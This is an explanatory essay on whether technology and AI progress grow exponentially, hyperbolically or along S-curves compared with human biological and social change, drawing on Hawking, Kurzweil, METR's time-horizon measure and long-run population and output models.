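# How fast technology and AI progress compared with human biological and social change

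## What is being compared, and how change is measured

Many writers on technology argue that machines improve exponentially while human bodies, habits and institutions barely change. Their usual example is now artificial intelligence (AI). Critics reply that the exponential pattern is local, is fading, or results from how people choose to measure change.

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the comparison its best-known form in December 2014, when an interviewer asked him about a new version of his communication system, which contained a basic form of AI. Full artificial intelligence, he said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete with it. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that people would stay in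 charge of the technology for "a decently long time". He expected full AI within a few decades, so he disagreed with Hawking more about its consequences than about the speed of change.

Hawking's remark compares how fast a machine could improve with how fast genes change. It leaves out how fast customs, laws and institutions change. The claim that "humans barely change" can be true of genes but false of laws, because a parliament can rewrite a statute within a year, while a gene variant spreads only as fast as people have children.

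All three rates appear in *Life in the Universe*, a lecture Hawking had given eighteen years earlier, in 1996. He argued, before anyone had sequenced a human genome, that evolution had made no detectable difference to human DNA in ten thousand years, while the knowledge people hand down in books had grown enormously. He expected legislatures to ban the genetic engineering of humans and some people to ignore the ban. The result would be a race of self-designing beings who improved themselves "at an ever-increasing rate", almost the same words he later used of machines. So Hawking was describing the slowness of natural selection, which he thought people might eventually get around.

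### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time is constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. In the simplest case, doubling the quantity also doubles its percentage growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

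*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the logistic curve as y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where y is the size, y′ its rate of change, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the equation is nearly y′ = ky, which is exponential growth. As y approaches L, that term shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop.

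The four series below all start at 100 and reach 110 after one step. The logistic series has a ceiling of 400.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| Exponential | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 161 | 259 | 673 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 110 | 122 | 138 | 183 | 1,100 | none (infinite at step 11) |
| Logistic | 100 | 110 | 121 | 132 | 156 | 219 | 326 |

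For the first three steps, the series stay within about 6 percent of one another, so an observer whose measurements could be off by 5 percent either way could not tell which process had produced them. By step 10, the hyperbolic series is more than five times the linear one.

Better data do not always help predict when growth will slow or where it will level off. Sandberg and colleagues show that the early part of an S-curve carries a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point. They constructed a family of curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Below that level, even an infinite number of perfect measurements could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. They also repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it spread. Until the epidemic reached its turning point, the fits kept placing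 that point close to the date of the forecast.

A dispute about AI follows this pattern. METR, a research non-profit, rates AI systems by their time horizon, the length of software task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR fitted an exponential to the results. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put the turning point at 6 June 2025. The paper also presents a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its trained reasoning. This model's projections are similar to those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, then diverge.

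Ge and colleagues say that both their curves and continued exponential growth are plausible. Their caution is warranted, because a logistic fit tends to place the turning point close to the date of writing even when the real one is still far off. METR kept adding systems to its plot until May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, still describe the rise as exponential. This counts against a turning point in June 2025, but it is little help in judging the two-part model, because the plot stopped two months before the projections were due to separate.

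### Two meanings of acceleration

"Acceleration" can mean that each year's absolute increase is larger than the last. All exponential growth accelerates in this sense. At a constant 10 percent a year, a quantity grows by 10 in a year that starts at 100 and by 20 in a year that starts at 200. The word can also mean that the percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. This happens in hyperbolic growth but not in exponential growth. Hawking's phrase "ever increasing rate" fits both meanings.

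David Roodman, who studied economic growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, claims in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that the world economy has tended to double faster as it has grown larger. He warns that people who read quickly will mistake this for exponential growth, in which the doubling time is constant. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas he supposes that the earliest doublings took millennia.

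The choice of vertical axis can hide or reveal the difference between exponential growth, which has a steady percentage rate, and growth whose percentage rate is rising. When Roodman plots world output since 10,000 BCE on an ordinary axis, the line looks flat for thousands of years and then shoots up. Any exponential looks much like that over enough doublings, so a steep curve on an ordinary axis is not evidence of anything beyond steady percentage growth. He then uses a logarithmic axis, which spaces $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion equally and turns an exponential into a straight line. World output still bends upwards on this axis, which means its percentage growth rate has risen.

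Much of the disagreement over whether progress is speeding up or slowing down comes from this ambiguity. Suppose a quantity of 1,000 grows by 3 percent, which adds 30, and later, at 2,000, grows by 2 percent, which adds 40. A commentator who compares the amounts added will report that growth has sped up, one who compares the percentages will report that it has slowed down, and both will be correct. S-curves add to the disagreement. In the logistic series above, the percentage rate falls from the start, but the absolute increases get larger until the series reaches 200, half its ceiling, between steps 8 and 9. Someone who watches only the absolute increases will therefore see no slowdown until the halfway point.

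### Why a rate needs a unit

The number of transistors on a chip, the frequency of a gene variant and the share of the public that holds an opinion have no natural common scale. Comparing how fast they change requires choosing a unit, and that choice can determine which one counts as fastest.

Even within a single subject, the choice of measure can make the same progress look linear or exponential. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects the records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs' ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use, rose linearly, by an average of 37.6 points a year, while the computing power they used grew exponentially, by 38 percent a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of about 242 points. The Elo scale is itself logarithmic, however, and a lead of 400 points corresponds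 to odds of ten to one. A steady gain of 37.6 points a year therefore means that a program's odds against a fixed opponent grew exponentially, by about 24 percent a year.

Chess, at least, has a rating scale that people and machines share. Thompson and colleagues report that in July 2021 the best program's rating was 665 points above the highest any human had reached.

Gene frequencies and opinion shares also cannot exceed 100 percent. A variant that 1 percent of people carry can double six times, to 64 percent, but not a seventh. Transistor counts have no built-in maximum. Ge and colleagues explain that METR introduced the time horizon partly because ordinary test scores stop at 100 percent and so cannot show whether ability is growing exponentially. If we measure technology by an open-ended count and human change by a percentage, our choice of measures determines which one will look exponential.

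In his 1996 lecture, Hawking compared biological and written information in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. He estimated that the useful information in human DNA changed by a few million bits over the several million years humans took to evolve from apes, or about one bit a year. Publishers brought out about 50,000 new books in English each year, or a hundred billion bits at two million bits a book. He granted that most of this was garbage, but estimated that useful written information still grew millions, perhaps billions, of times faster than useful information in DNA changed.

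However, Hawking counted only the net change in DNA that had lasted through millions of years of selection, while his count for books started with everything in print. A comparable count for genes would include every new mutation in every newborn, most of which are also useless. Each newborn carries some dozens of new mutations, and more than a hundred million babies are born each year, so the total is in the billions. Counting this way removes most of the hundred-billion-fold gap. Hawking's discount for garbage in books reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, because nobody knows how much of this year's printed information will still matter in a million years.

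Equal multiples of METR's time horizon do not represent equal progress in AI. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the time horizon is a statistical estimate, whereas the transistor counts behind Moore's law directly measure a physical quantity. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The exponential trend in METR's plot still holds despite this finding.

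The time horizon also treats human performance as fixed. It measures task length by how long engineers recruited by METR took or, for 29 percent of the tasks, by expert estimates. If engineers became twice as fast at every task, the same AI system would have a time horizon half as long. The scale is useful for comparing AI systems with one another, but it cannot measure change in humans.

Two kinds of measure carry over reasonably well from one field to another. The first is proportional change per unit of time, which works for transistor counts and also for bones and teeth, where biologists use a version called the darwin. Laws and customs have no size to measure as a percentage, so they need the second kind, a waiting time, such as the delay between an invention and society's adjustment to it, which the sociologist William Ogburn called cultural lag.

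### Where the disagreement lies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that technological progress as a whole is exponential because each advance helps to make the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Some researchers who study world population and output hold that long-run growth has been faster than exponential. Some economists and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who has spent much of his career fitting S-curves, argue that progress is slowing or soon will. Others hold that new technology changes life only as fast as people and institutions adopt it.

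*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides participants in the debate over AI into transformationalists, who believe that continued AI development will change society profoundly, and skeptics, who doubt that AI can or will do so. Strong transformationalists regard the change as inevitable, while weak ones regard it as likely. Weak skeptics are willing to forecast over long periods but dispute the rate or the model, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making.

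According to Fisher and Severini, technical facts about AI explain less of the disagreement than three other questions do. The first is whether a non-biological intelligence is possible at all. The other two bear directly on the comparison of speeds: how much history a forecast may draw on, and what trajectory to assume. They describe three possible trajectories. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, progress stagnates; if the two keep pace, progress is steady; if innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks, growth becomes self-reinforcing.

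The long dispute between Kurzweil and Modis supports this reading. Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, so they were using largely the same data. Modis thinks the growth that Kurzweil calls exponential is the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil thinks they disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off.

Fisher and Severini then claim that none of the three questions is open to scientific proof. They base this on their reading of prominent authors, many of whom argue on the scale of centuries or of the whole history of the universe. The claim is hard to fault at that scale, but it is too strong over a few years. The two-part S-curve model and METR's exponential imply different time horizons for 2027, and tests of new AI systems can show which is closer, provided that METR or someone else can still measure tasks of that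 length.

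## The argument that progress accelerates exponentially

In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil argued that the pace of technical progress doubles about every ten years. If so, the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He wrote that most people expect the future to change at the pace they have recently lived through, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He called this the "intuitive linear" view and considered it the most important mistake forecasters make.

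### The steps of the argument

Kurzweil argues that feedback accelerates progress. People use the tools of one period to make those of the next, so better tools bring the next improvement sooner. Engineers, for example, design new computers with software that runs on old ones. He thinks the same feedback drove biological evolution, which moved faster once DNA gave living things a way to record designs that worked. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), a later and shorter version of the argument, he writes that evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create newer technology.

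On this account, technology continues evolution by faster means. Kurzweil (2005) writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that the most advanced mammals added about one cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, while engineers were doubling the capacity of computers roughly every year. A cubic inch is a little over 1 percent of a human-sized brain. Kurzweil grants that intelligence depends on more than brain size or computing capacity.

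In a second feedback loop, cheaper computing leads people to find more uses for it and spend more on improving it. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005. Kurzweil concludes that the growth rate itself rises exponentially, a pattern he calls double exponential growth. Unlike hyperbolic growth, it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

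Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, with progress flattening as it nears its limits. Engineers then turn to a different technology that does the same job, and a new S-curve begins. He calls this switch a paradigm shift. In his account, exponential growth continues across the whole series of technologies, not within any one of them.

Critics often reply that exponential growth always uses up some resource it needs, as rabbits in Australia ran out of food and space. Kurzweil answers that technological growth produces its own main resource, better tools, and that human ingenuity and changing markets keep providing new things to try. He accepts that matter and energy limit computing, but doesn't expect this to constrain growth for a couple of centuries. He also accepts that unaided humans cannot think fast enough to sustain the pace he forecasts. Faster-thinking machines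 would have to take over much of the research, so his figures for later in the century depend on AI.

### Five generations of computing hardware

Computing is his main example. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy for 49 calculators and computers from five generations of hardware across the twentieth century.

| Generation | Kurzweil's example |
| --- | --- |
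| Electromechanical calculators | Machines for the 1890 US census |
| Relays | The "Robinson" code-breaking machine of the Second World War |
| Vacuum tubes | The CBS computer that predicted Eisenhower's election |
| Transistors | Computers for the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | The personal computer to which he dictated the essay |

Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth generation. Kurzweil prefers to measure speed per dollar because it also captures improvements in how engineers design the rest of the computer.

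On a logarithmic axis his 49 machines do not form a straight line but curve upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. In percentages, that is growth of 26, then 41, then 100 percent a year. He fitted a formula to the data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

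The formula gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2050.

In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil described the same measure, the price-performance of computing, as a straight line on a logarithmic graph. That means growth at a constant exponential rate, without the second exponential. The law may also have become narrower. In 2001 he applied it to all technology and to any evolutionary process, but a review of the 2024 book for the Cato Institute presents it as the claim that information technologies get exponentially better and cheaper. That claim is easier to defend, but it does not by itself support a figure for the progress of technology as a whole.

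The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a new technology will be ready to take over when the old one levels off. Kurzweil relies on four such transitions, all in one industry with fast-growing demand, and nothing guarantees another. Passenger travel went through similar transitions, from horses to railways to propeller aircraft to jets, but airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

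Computing has not followed the sequence Kurzweil expected. In 2001 he thought Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over. The newest machines on an updated version of his graph are graphics processors, which are still integrated circuits. A defender could count these highly parallel chips as a sixth paradigm. Kurzweil defines a paradigm as a method or approach to solving a problem, which is loose enough to allow either classification.

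### The feedback as equations

Kurzweil also wrote a simple model of the feedback and revised it in the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, available online as *SingularityisNear Appendix*. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is plain exponential growth.

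He then adds spending on computing, N, and lets it also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending times speed, dW/dt = c₂NV. Its percentage growth rate becomes c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. Spending can outgrow the world economy only until computing takes up a large share of the economy. After that, c₄ can be no higher than the economy's growth rate, so the growth rate of knowledge rises much more slowly.

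The model depends most on the assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. If discoveries instead get harder as knowledge accumulates, so that with constant spending knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of W, then W eventually grows only as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If each discovery makes the next one easier, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W^1.5, W becomes infinite at a finite date. Plain exponential growth is the borderline between these cases. Kurzweil shows that his final formula fits the twentieth-century price record, but this fit cannot confirm the assumption about knowledge, because nobody has measured W.

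### Where the 20,000 years come from

A short calculation reproduces Kurzweil's best-known figure, about 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century. If the progress made in 2001 counts as one "year of progress" and the rate doubles every decade, the rate reaches 2 after ten years, 4 after twenty and 1,024 after a hundred. Counting each decade at its final rate gives a total for the century of 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress.

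This method overstates the total, because the rate reaches its final value only at the end of each decade. Using the rate at the start of each decade gives 10,230, which is too low. If the rate rises continuously, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, which is (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,760.

| Years of progress | Start-of-decade rate | Continuous growth | End-of-decade rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
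| First decade | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Second decade | 20 | 29 | 40 |
| Third decade | 40 | 58 | 80 |
| Tenth decade | 5,120 | 7,387 | 10,240 |
| Whole century | 10,230 | 14,760 | 20,460 |

Kurzweil's other figures suggest that he used end-of-decade rates. He wrote in 2001 that a century of progress would take only 25 years, which is 20 + 40 + half of 80. With continuous growth it would take 30. In 2005 he put the whole twentieth century at about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and the same method run backwards gives 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 20. (The 2001 essay has 25.)

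The total depends far more on the doubling time than on the method. If the rate doubles every 12 years instead of every 10, the continuous total drops from 14,760 to about 5,570. If it doubles every 20 years, the total is about 900. With a 10-year doubling time, half of the century's progress would come in its last decade and less than 1 percent in its first 25 years, so events since 2001 can do little to confirm the total.

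Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the next twenty years of progress would take 14 years and the following twenty only 7. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, tries to show that this calculation leads to absurdity by continuing to halve the time. After fifteen steps, some 27 years on, as much technological change as in the whole twentieth century would take eight hours.

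However many steps Bess takes, though, they never add up to more than 28 years, so he has described a rate of progress that grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite around 2028. Under Kurzweil's rule, the rate doubles every decade, which gives steps of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth step still takes eleven months. Kurzweil invited the misreading, since his own figures of 14 and 7 years only roughly match this rule. Bess also argues that every exponential process runs out eventually, as a nuclear chain reaction uses up its fuel or blows it apart. Kurzweil already accepts this for each single technology, so they disagree about whether it also applies to the chain of technologies that replace one another.

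It remains unclear what a year of progress means. Kurzweil measures the pace of progress by how quickly paradigm shifts follow one another, and he wrote that in 2001 they took only a few years. If each took five years, 20,460 years of progress would be about 4,100 paradigm shifts, and by 2100 a new one would arrive every two days. There is no agreed list of paradigm shifts, so nobody can count them the way engineers count transistors.

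Kurzweil expected the 25 years after 2001 to bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate. That period ends in 2026, but there is no way to check whether a century's worth of progress has occurred. His example was self-replicating machines built by nanotechnology, which a Nobel laureate had told him were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but said this would take only 25 calendar years. Engineers are still far from building them.

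### The milestone chart

For evidence from outside computing, Kurzweil uses a chart of major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Complex cells, the next event after the origin of life, took two billion years to appear, while the Web followed the personal computer after fourteen years. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, and Kurzweil takes this as proof of continual acceleration.

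The line on Kurzweil's chart slopes at roughly 45 degrees, which means that the wait for the next event is always about the same fraction of the time left before the present. If the fraction is two-thirds, an event 900 million years ago is followed by another 300 million years ago and a third 100 million years ago. This pattern is hyperbolic rather than exponential, because the waits shrink towards zero at the present day. If the pace had instead doubled at regular intervals, the points would form a straight line only on a chart with a linear horizontal axis.

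His account of history has the same feature. He writes that a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and a few years around 2000. The pace therefore doubled about five times in a thousand years, or once every two centuries. At one doubling per decade, it would have doubled a hundred times. The ten-year doubling time must therefore be recent, and the 2001 essay also says that the acceleration is itself speeding up.

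The more common objections concern the choice of events. People who list milestones give the telephone, the computer, the personal computer and the Web separate entries, but give agriculture, which took thousands of years to develop and spread, only one. They have better records of recent events and cannot yet tell which ones will look minor in ten thousand years. Any list made this way will have shorter gaps between events near the present, whether or not change has sped up.

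Kurzweil's axes make such lists look orderly. Suppose a woman writes down what happened to her 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 days ago. The gaps between these events are 700, 200, 70 and 20 days, and on Kurzweil's axes they form an almost straight line, which makes her life seem to accelerate towards today. If she repeats the exercise next year, the line will point to that day instead. Events at equal intervals would give a flat line, so the chart does show that the listed events get closer together towards the present. But it can't distinguish real acceleration from the compilers' closer view of recent times.

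Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked events to fit the trend. He combined fifteen lists, most of them compiled by other people for other purposes, and found the same trend. The sources included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Modis, who contributed two of the fifteen lists, grouped the events into 28 clusters and again got roughly a straight line.

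This answers the objection about personal selection but not the one about recent events, because all the compilers were looking back from about the same date. Combining their lists averages out disagreements over dates but keeps any bias they share. Lists from 1800 or 1900 would be a better test. If the events in those lists also become more frequent towards the year of writing, the compilers' viewpoint explains much of the slope. The chart is a poor way to measure how much of the acceleration is real, but some of it surely is, since far more new technologies appeared in the past thousand years than in any thousand years of the Old Stone Age.

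### How his dated predictions have fared

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil listed predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. They are specific enough for other people to score, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses them as one of its five case studies.

In his 2010 review, Kurzweil rated 86 percent of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong judged about half of the predictions for 2009 right and half wrong. Armstrong also split Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers rated. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results: 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

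Kurzweil's score differs from the volunteers' partly because they graded differently. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report on the 2009 predictions, notes that Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently. They may also have read a sentence such as "computers are invisible" differently, as a claim about all computers, most of them or a few. One reader rescored some of the predictions, counting each as correct only if every part was, and put Kurzweil at 10 to 20 percent where Armstrong had given him more than 50. The volunteers' scores deserve more weight than Kurzweil's because the volunteers had no stake in the result, but no single percentage is reliable.

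The volunteers agreed unanimously that five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were false. All five concerned virtual presence, such as phone calls with lifelike three-dimensional images and a convincing artificial sense of touch. Kurzweil also expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019, but the world average that year was about 73. The volunteers gave their highest marks to his social predictions that an underclass would persist and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption, neither of which depends on exponential growth.

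Two predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, were false in 2019 but looked true a year later. The equipment had existed for years, but people did not use it that widely until a pandemic made them. Such forecasts depend on both what engineers can build and what people choose to do, so their failure does not refute an exponential trend in the technology. It does weaken Kurzweil's larger claim that life as a whole changes as fast as the technology does.

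Some of his defenders argue that he is right but early, since many of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. He may be about ten years early throughout, in which case most of his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029. Or he may expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does, in which case they will take until 2039. The second error would damage the law much more, because it would turn a ten-year doubling time into a twenty-year one and cut 14,760 years of progress to about 900.

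Being early is also a failure by Kurzweil's own standard. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he began studying rates of technological change because he had seen that bad timing often causes technology businesses to fail.

His record on AI is better. In 2001 he expected computers to read and model written documents by the second decade of the century, and by 2020 developers were training language models on large parts of the web. He had listed training neural networks as one way to do this, though he thought copying the brain from detailed scans was more promising. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse well enough for judges to take it for a human. He told Science Friday that experts at a Stanford conference put this a hundred years away on average, and that now "everybody" accepts his date. That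 is an exaggeration, but the forecast no longer looks eccentric.

His other famous date is 2045, for the singularity, a period of change so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds that this forecast rests largely on extrapolated hardware, plus a guess at how much computing would disrupt society. If a machine passes a demanding Turing test by 2029, that will be good evidence for forecasting AI from the falling price of computation, but much weaker evidence that technology as a whole doubles its pace every decade, because the virtual reality and medical predictions came from the same book and the same law.

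## The argument that growth is faster than exponential

Kurzweil's equations produce exponential growth only if a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Some economists and population researchers base their models on the number of people instead, and conclude that growth was faster than exponential for most of history. In their account, more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output keeps more people alive, so each round of this loop makes the next one faster.

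Ideas differ from the other inputs in the loop because any number of people can use one at the same time. A second plough helps one more farmer, while every farmer can copy a better plough design. An economy that doubles its land, workers and tools will roughly double its output. If its ideas improve as well, output will more than double.

The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a formal model in 1993. In a simple version, output equals A·P^α, where A is the level of technology and P is the population. The exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less output than the last. The model follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that output per person stays at subsistence level, because any surplus lets more children survive. Output is therefore proportional to P, so A is proportional to P^(1−α), and population can grow only when technology does. The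 model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea and that each idea improves technology by the same percentage. Doubling the population then doubles the number of ideas a year, which doubles the percentage growth rates of both technology and population.

### The equation and its finite date

The general form of the argument is

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

where y is population or output. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, a·y^b. A b of 0 gives exponential growth, and any b above 0 gives hyperbolic growth. In the simple version of Kremer's model b is 1. With b at 0.5, y has to quadruple before the growth rate doubles.

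To solve the equation, collect the y terms on one side, as y^(−(1+b)) dy = a dt, and integrate from a starting value y₀:

y = (y₀^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

The expression in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(a·b·y₀^b), when y becomes infinite. The growth rate at the start is a·y₀^b, so the time from the start until y becomes infinite is 1/(b × the starting growth rate).

By the same solution, going from y to 2y takes y^(−b)·(1 − 2^(−b))/(a·b) years, and each later doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. If b = 1 and the first doubling takes 64 years, the next three take 32, 16 and 8 years, and the infinite series of doublings takes 128 years in total. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) estimates b = 0.55 for world output. With that value, the first three doublings take 64, 44 and 30 years, and the whole series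 takes about 202 years.

### The population record

In a November 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted this equation to world population. They argued that a larger human population could grow faster because people can communicate and so work together against nature. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a bottle.

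They used 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they found a value of b close to 1. Their formula gives the population as about 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, and it matched the estimates with a typical error of 7 percent. They dated infinite population to Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster did not really believe that the population would become infinite.

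Kremer extended the population record back to one million BCE and used a different test. He calculated the average growth rate between each estimate and the next, then checked whether that rate rose with the population at the start of the interval. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimate of b for the period up to 1960 was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Population was growing by about 2 percent a year in 1960, so a b of 1.22 implies that it would become infinite about 41 years later, around 2001, though Kremer made no such forecast. He ended this fit in 1960 because fertility began to fall soon afterwards, and he added a correction to his model for the slowdown.

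### The output record

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one smooth curve was the right description of long-term growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he used 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. He fitted three periods of ordinary exponential growth, each much faster than the last, and estimated from the data how abruptly one gave way to the next.

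| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 percent. The best single hyperbolic curve had an error of 10 percent and became infinite in 2004. Hanson's model fits better partly because it has eight adjustable numbers, while the hyperbolic curve has at most three.

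Hanson then extrapolated from only two earlier speed-ups, supposing that a fourth mode would arrive and bring a speed-up like one of them. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by 144 or 246 gives a new doubling time of one to two weeks. In the final version of the paper, from December 2000, Hanson expected a doubling time of days and called the evidence weak.

His description of the industrial mode has also matched the data poorly. In the earlier version of the paper, industry overtakes farming as the main source of growth only in 2020. World output should then have been growing about 5.5 percent a year, halfway between the growth rates of the two modes. It actually grew an average of 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

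Roodman returned to a single equation and added random shocks that raise or lower output at every moment. Each shock affects all later growth, so an epidemic could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He fitted this model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and found a value of 0.55 for b, with a standard error of 0.05. In half of the model's possible futures from 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047. Using other selections of the data moved this median date to between 2041 and 2060. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen has a similar model reaching infinity around 2040.

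However, Roodman's median date was 2031 when he used only data up to 2000, and adding the next nineteen years of data moved it to 2047. Since 1960, actual output has come in lower and lower within the range that his model predicts. By the rule for the time left, with b at 0.55, output reaches infinity in 2047 only if it was growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, nearly twice the average since 2000. Using the actual average moves the date to about 2069.

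The equation also fits population much better than it fits living standards. When Roodman fitted it to output per person, that output had already become infinite by 6600 BCE in the typical simulated history. Before the industrial revolution, growth in world output was mostly growth in population, so it is weak evidence about whether ordinary life was changing faster.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either. He points out that if output feeds back into every input, including population and technology, a growth model tends to explode or collapse and almost never settles at a steady rate. In one of his simulations, accelerating growth uses up natural resources, and output then falls to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

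### Two forecasts that named a date

The historian Henry Adams predicted runaway growth half a century before von Foerster. As Fisher and Severini recount, Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to propose a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general in 1904. By 1909 he had extended it to human thought, which he expected to follow "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Steady doubling, as he had found in coal, never reaches infinity in a finite time, so the later forecast needed doubling times that kept getting shorter. Human thought had not taken off this way by the end of 2025, but Adams had no unit for thought, so nobody could have measured how far off he was along the way.

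Von Foerster's formula is easy to check because it predicts the population for every year. For the beginning of October 2026, about five weeks before its final date, it predicts roughly 1.7 trillion people.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
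| October 2026 | about 1,700 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the forecast looked too low. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. By then, growth no longer followed the formula, which needs the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3 percent in the mid-1990s. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and has since dropped below 1 percent. Population stayed ahead of the forecast for decades after its growth rate began to fall because it had been growing faster than the formula required in 1960.

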